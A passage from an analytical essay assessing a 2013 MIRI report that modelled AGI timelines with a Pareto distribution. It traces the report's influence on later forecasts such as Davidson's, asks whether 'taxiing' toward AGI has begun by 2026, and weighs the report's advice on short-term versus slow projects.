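Davidson averaged over several sets of inputs because none was clearly right. In his central case, calendar years, researcher-years and computing power each started with 30% of the weight, and the remaining 10% went to the possibility that AGI is impossible. He then shifted weight away from the versions in which AGI before 2020 had been most likely. This gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. More conservative inputs gave 1% by 2036, and inputs more favorable to early AGI gave 18%.

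These 2021 forecasts deliberately left out evidence about what AI systems could do, with one exception. Davidson considered the possibility that the state of the technology ruled out AGI before the end of 2025, and assuming that it did lowered his central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. He expected that other reasonable distributions, given the same beliefs about difficulty, would change his estimate by less than a factor of two. This supports the conclusion from the tables above that the estimate depends mainly on the inputs and less on the choice of a Pareto curve.

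All these inputs make more work for the reader. Hanson (2020), in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, contrasted ideal mathematical papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with papers that scatter them throughout and make readers search for them. Fallenstein and Mennen's formula is much easier to inspect, but one of its strongest assumptions, that β is zero, is easy to overlook because it appears only as a term missing from the formula.

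The academic reviewer also objected to combining everything into one probability, because a single number doesn't show whether a coin is known to be fair or has an unknown bias. In reply, Davidson worked through an example in which investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and nothing if it is far, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Four out of five equally credible models put AGI far away. Averaging the models favours not investing, which is worth 1 compared with 0.6 for investing. The reviewer preferred to minimise the largest possible regret. That rule favours investing, where the largest regret is 1, over not investing, where it is 2.

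## What became of the report, its forecast and its advice?

Few later works cite Fallenstein and Mennen's report. Davidson used it for a few specific points, and there is little sign that anyone else built on it.

### Citations and resemblances

The report is one of 24 entries in AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* (2015), a catalogue of forecasts that came with substantial reasoning. The entry gives a median of about 60 years, on the basis that the field was then about 60 years old. A median equal to the elapsed time implies α = 1, so this is presumably the exponent behind the headline figure. The same inputs give a 33% chance of taxiing within 30 years, so the 13% in the machine-written abstract, whose figures are inconsistent, looks even more like a mistake.

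The entry describes the event as a clear sign that human-level AI is "imminent", which is narrower than what Fallenstein and Mennen meant. Their event could also occur if researchers got a clear idea of how far away human-level AI was and found that it was 40 years. Most of the other entries date human-level AI itself, so someone skimming the list could easily mistake the 60 years for the wait for AGI.

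Muehlhauser led MIRI when the report came out and presumably knew of it, but the review of AI timelines he wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2015 and 2016 doesn't list it as a source. The omission may mean little, because he did no literature search and relied heavily on AI Impacts, whose list is among his sources. His 70% interval for human-level AI was 10 to 120 years. For taxiing, a Pareto distribution with α = 1 and 60 elapsed years gives a 70% interval of about 11 to 340 years. The lower ends are close, but he got his by listing abilities that AI still lacked and guessing how long they would take.

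Davidson made the most use of the report, in his 2021 work for Open Philanthropy. Three of Davidson's footnotes cite it:

- One credits it with forecasting an event's precursors instead of the event. Davidson's example is forecasting when there will be unmistakable signs of the date at which people will colonise Mars.
- Another cites it for using the years of failed effort as the minimum of a Pareto distribution.
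- The last thanks its authors for an objection to the normal distribution, whose hazard keeps rising in the tail. After 500 years of failure, a forecaster using one would be more confident than ever about the following year.

Davidson wrongly says in his main text that the Pareto distribution covers the time until AGI is developed, though he describes it correctly in his footnote on precursors. His list of earlier appearances of his mathematics includes the philosopher Rudolf Carnap and several statistical works, but not the MIRI report. He clearly read the report, but he doesn't say that his framework came from it.

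Other similarities are weaker evidence of influence. A footnote in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses "Lindy's Law" to suggest that a trend will last about as long as it already has. This is the α = 1 rule applied to a benchmark, but the footnote cites no source, and Gott had published the rule 20 years before Fallenstein and Mennen wrote. The project also does not include elapsed time among the five ways of forecasting AGI that it compares: expert opinion, intuition, revenue growth, computing power relative to the brain, and benchmark trends.

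### Has taxiing begun?

With α = 1, the model gave taxiing a 19% chance of starting by the end of 2026. Taxiing has started if anyone now has a clear idea of how much work remains.

The best evidence that it has is that forecasters can now name the remaining steps and try to measure the distance to them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes about half the time. The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027, extrapolates these time horizons to an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human programmers. The forecasters adjust for slower growth in computing power and staff, and for AI speeding up its own development. Two more stages follow, a "superhuman AI researcher"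 that makes human researchers unnecessary, and then self-improvement up to superintelligence. Many of the inputs are guesses, as the forecasters admit, but in 2013 nobody had a comparable list of steps.

By late 2026, METR had estimated that Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, was improving AI about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

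The same group's record over the previous 20 months is a reason for caution. It had moved its dates much later in December 2025, then earlier in both AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Forecast made | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, earlier model | Superhuman coder (a faster automated coder) | 2027 to 2028 |
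| December 2025, new model | Superhuman coder | 2032 |
| December 2025, Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026, Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid 2028 |
| August 2026, Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds by the end of 2028 |
| November 2026, all authors | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |

Events explain only part of this movement. In December 2025 the forecasters put full coding automation three to five years later than before, mainly because they had improved the model. The largest correction, about two years, came from expecting less help from AI before it could do all the coding, and part of that came from fixing a bug. In August 2026 they wrote that their method had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knew what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. If revising the model can move the forecast by several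 years, we don't have a very clear idea of when full coding automation will arrive.

Forecasts for the same year have gone wrong too. In March, Cotra (2026) revisited her January predictions in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She had expected the longest time horizon to grow from about five hours to about 24 by the end of the year. Within weeks, a model with a horizon of roughly 12 hours came out, and her forecasts already seemed much too conservative. Time horizons, the best measure of how close AGI is, were also becoming less precise as models improved. The 95% confidence interval for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks left that were hard enough for it.

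*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found an error in the other direction. Measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo later revised to 75%. By November, METR's estimate implied that the acceleration from AI was five months ahead of the scenario.

Informed people also still disagree. Ord set out a range of forecasts in *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay on how to plan around them, published by the research nonprofit Forethought. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI equivalent to a country of geniuses would almost certainly exist by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, put the median date for automating all remote work at 2045. Ord's own median for AI that transforms the world was 2038, with an 80% interval from three years to a hundred. These forecasts predate the acceleration METR reported,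 and some would probably be earlier now.

A forecast that later proves right isn't enough for taxiing either, because a clear idea has to be one that other people have good reason to trust. The AI Futures Project notes that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has since 2001 given even odds of human-level AGI by 2028, and that Kurzweil has stuck to 2029 since 1999. If AGI arrives on schedule, both will have been right about the remaining distance long before 2013. But at the time, nobody had a good way to tell that their forecasts were better than Moravec's 1988 prediction of human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010.

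Taxiing probably began in 2025 or 2026, when a few forecasters started estimating the remaining steps from measurements, though it hasn't begun if their estimates also have to be stable and widely accepted. Either way, the ignorance that justified the model is gone. In December 2026, 70 years after Dartmouth, the α = 1 formula would give a median wait of another 70 years just for taxiing to begin, far longer than even Erdil's forecast, and a 1.4% chance of it beginning in the next year.

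### Waiting for an agreed signal

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued that general agreement would never come. He cited an experiment in which smoke drifted into a room where students were filling in a form. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with people who ignored the smoke mostly stayed put because they were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone who hears it knows that it is acceptable to leave, even though it is often weaker evidence of fire than smoke.

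Yudkowsky expected many signs that AGI was near, but he thought people would always be able to dispute them and even the builders might not know how close they were. One of his examples was Wilbur Wright, who thought powered flight was 50 years away only two years before he and his brother achieved it. Yudkowsky was answering people who said AGI was too far away for anyone to do useful work on it yet.

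This is a problem for a milestone that depends on what "we" know. If taxiing requires general agreement, Yudkowsky's argument implies that it won't begin before AGI, contrary to the model. If only the best-informed forecasters need to know, it can begin without most people noticing. Under either definition, a government that planned to act once taxiing began could fail to act in time.

Events since 2017 support Yudkowsky in part. Ord mentions a February 2026 piece in *Nature* which argued that the best existing AI already counted as AGI. He sets the bar higher but accepts that the matter is debatable, so people now disagree even about whether AGI has arrived. However, opinion has moved without an alarm. Over five years, the average expected wait for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about five. Many people who once doubted that AGI would come this century now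 expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, and others call that a long timeline.

### What one outcome can show

Even an undisputed start to taxiing in 2026 would be weak evidence about whether the Pareto model was right, because an event with a 19% chance is not very surprising whether or not it happens. It would be more useful to compare the model's forecast with the probabilities that other forecasts from 2013 would have given.

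| Forecast from 2013 | Chance of taxiing by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Normal curve, median 57 years, standard deviation 20 | 1% |
| Laplace-style model, first-year chance of 1/300 | 4% |
| Constant hazard, median 57 years | 15% |
| Pareto, α = 1 | 19% |
| Scale invariance in research effort, growing 4.3% a year | 43% |

If taxiing has begun, that favours the Pareto model over the normal curve by about 13 to 1, but over a constant hazard by only 1.3 to 1. It favours the model based on research effort over the Pareto model by more than two to one. If taxiing hasn't begun, the normal curve does slightly better than the Pareto model, and the effort model does somewhat worse. So an early start would be good evidence against a narrow bell curve, but it couldn't show that the hazard was falling, which is what distinguishes the Pareto model.

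### Short-term strategies

MIRI quotes the report as advising that a Pareto distribution calls for "a much greater emphasis on short-term strategies" than a less skewed one with the same median. Suppose one plan works only if taxiing starts within ten years, and another works only if it starts later. Under the normal curve in the table, the quick plan is the better choice only if its success would be worth about 100 times as much as the slow plan's. Under the Pareto model with α = 1, the figure is about six. That is a big change, although a constant hazard already lowers the figure to eight.

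Most short-term plans depend on when AGI itself arrives, which weakens the argument. If take-off always came five years after taxiing began, the quick plan would have to be worth 11 times as much. Compared with a bell curve, the Pareto distribution also makes very long waits more likely, so by the same reasoning very slow projects deserve more emphasis too.

A larger gap in the argument is that a plan's value depends on how much it can achieve in each scenario, as well as on how probable that scenario is. In his essay for Forethought, Ord agrees that governments and civil society should give an early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify, because that is when they would be least prepared. But he suspects that people already working on AI risk give too little attention to slow projects. A new research field or organisation achieves little in its first three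 years, but its effects can compound. Giving What We Can, which he helped start in 2009 to encourage donations, had more than 10,000 members 17 years later.

Ord's other example is writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. If a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it is still the best about half the time once the chance of an early arrival is included. On the other side, few people work on AI safety now compared with how many probably will later, so direct work today may count for more. Ord thinks that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

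The case for slow projects was even stronger for someone choosing in 2013. Under the Pareto model with α = 1, taxiing had only an 8% chance of starting within five years, so a five-year project kept at least 92% of its value. AI governance, which Ord remembers as an unfamiliar idea around 2016, had hundreds of practitioners ten years later. Anyone who took the report as a reason to avoid slow projects would have missed that opportunity.

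Readers who replied to the essay defended the emphasis on short timelines. One saw a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years, which would roughly halve the value of Ord's book. This reader also thought that work aimed at the near future accomplishes more, because it is easier to plan for a world that has changed little and the danger is greater if AGI comes soon. Another doubted that people working on AI risk were hedging well, arguing that they put too much effort into making AI safe and too little into slowing it down, even though safety research is less likely to succeed in time if timelines are short.

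The disagreement is therefore partly about when AGI will arrive. If the November 2026 forecasts are right, a book begun now will probably come out too late to matter, and Ord's 20% discount is much too small. If Ord's distribution is right, it would be a serious mistake to drop every five-year project. The first reader replied that plans for an early arrival usually remain useful if AGI comes late, but a research field that needs ten years to mature is of little help if AGI comes in two years.
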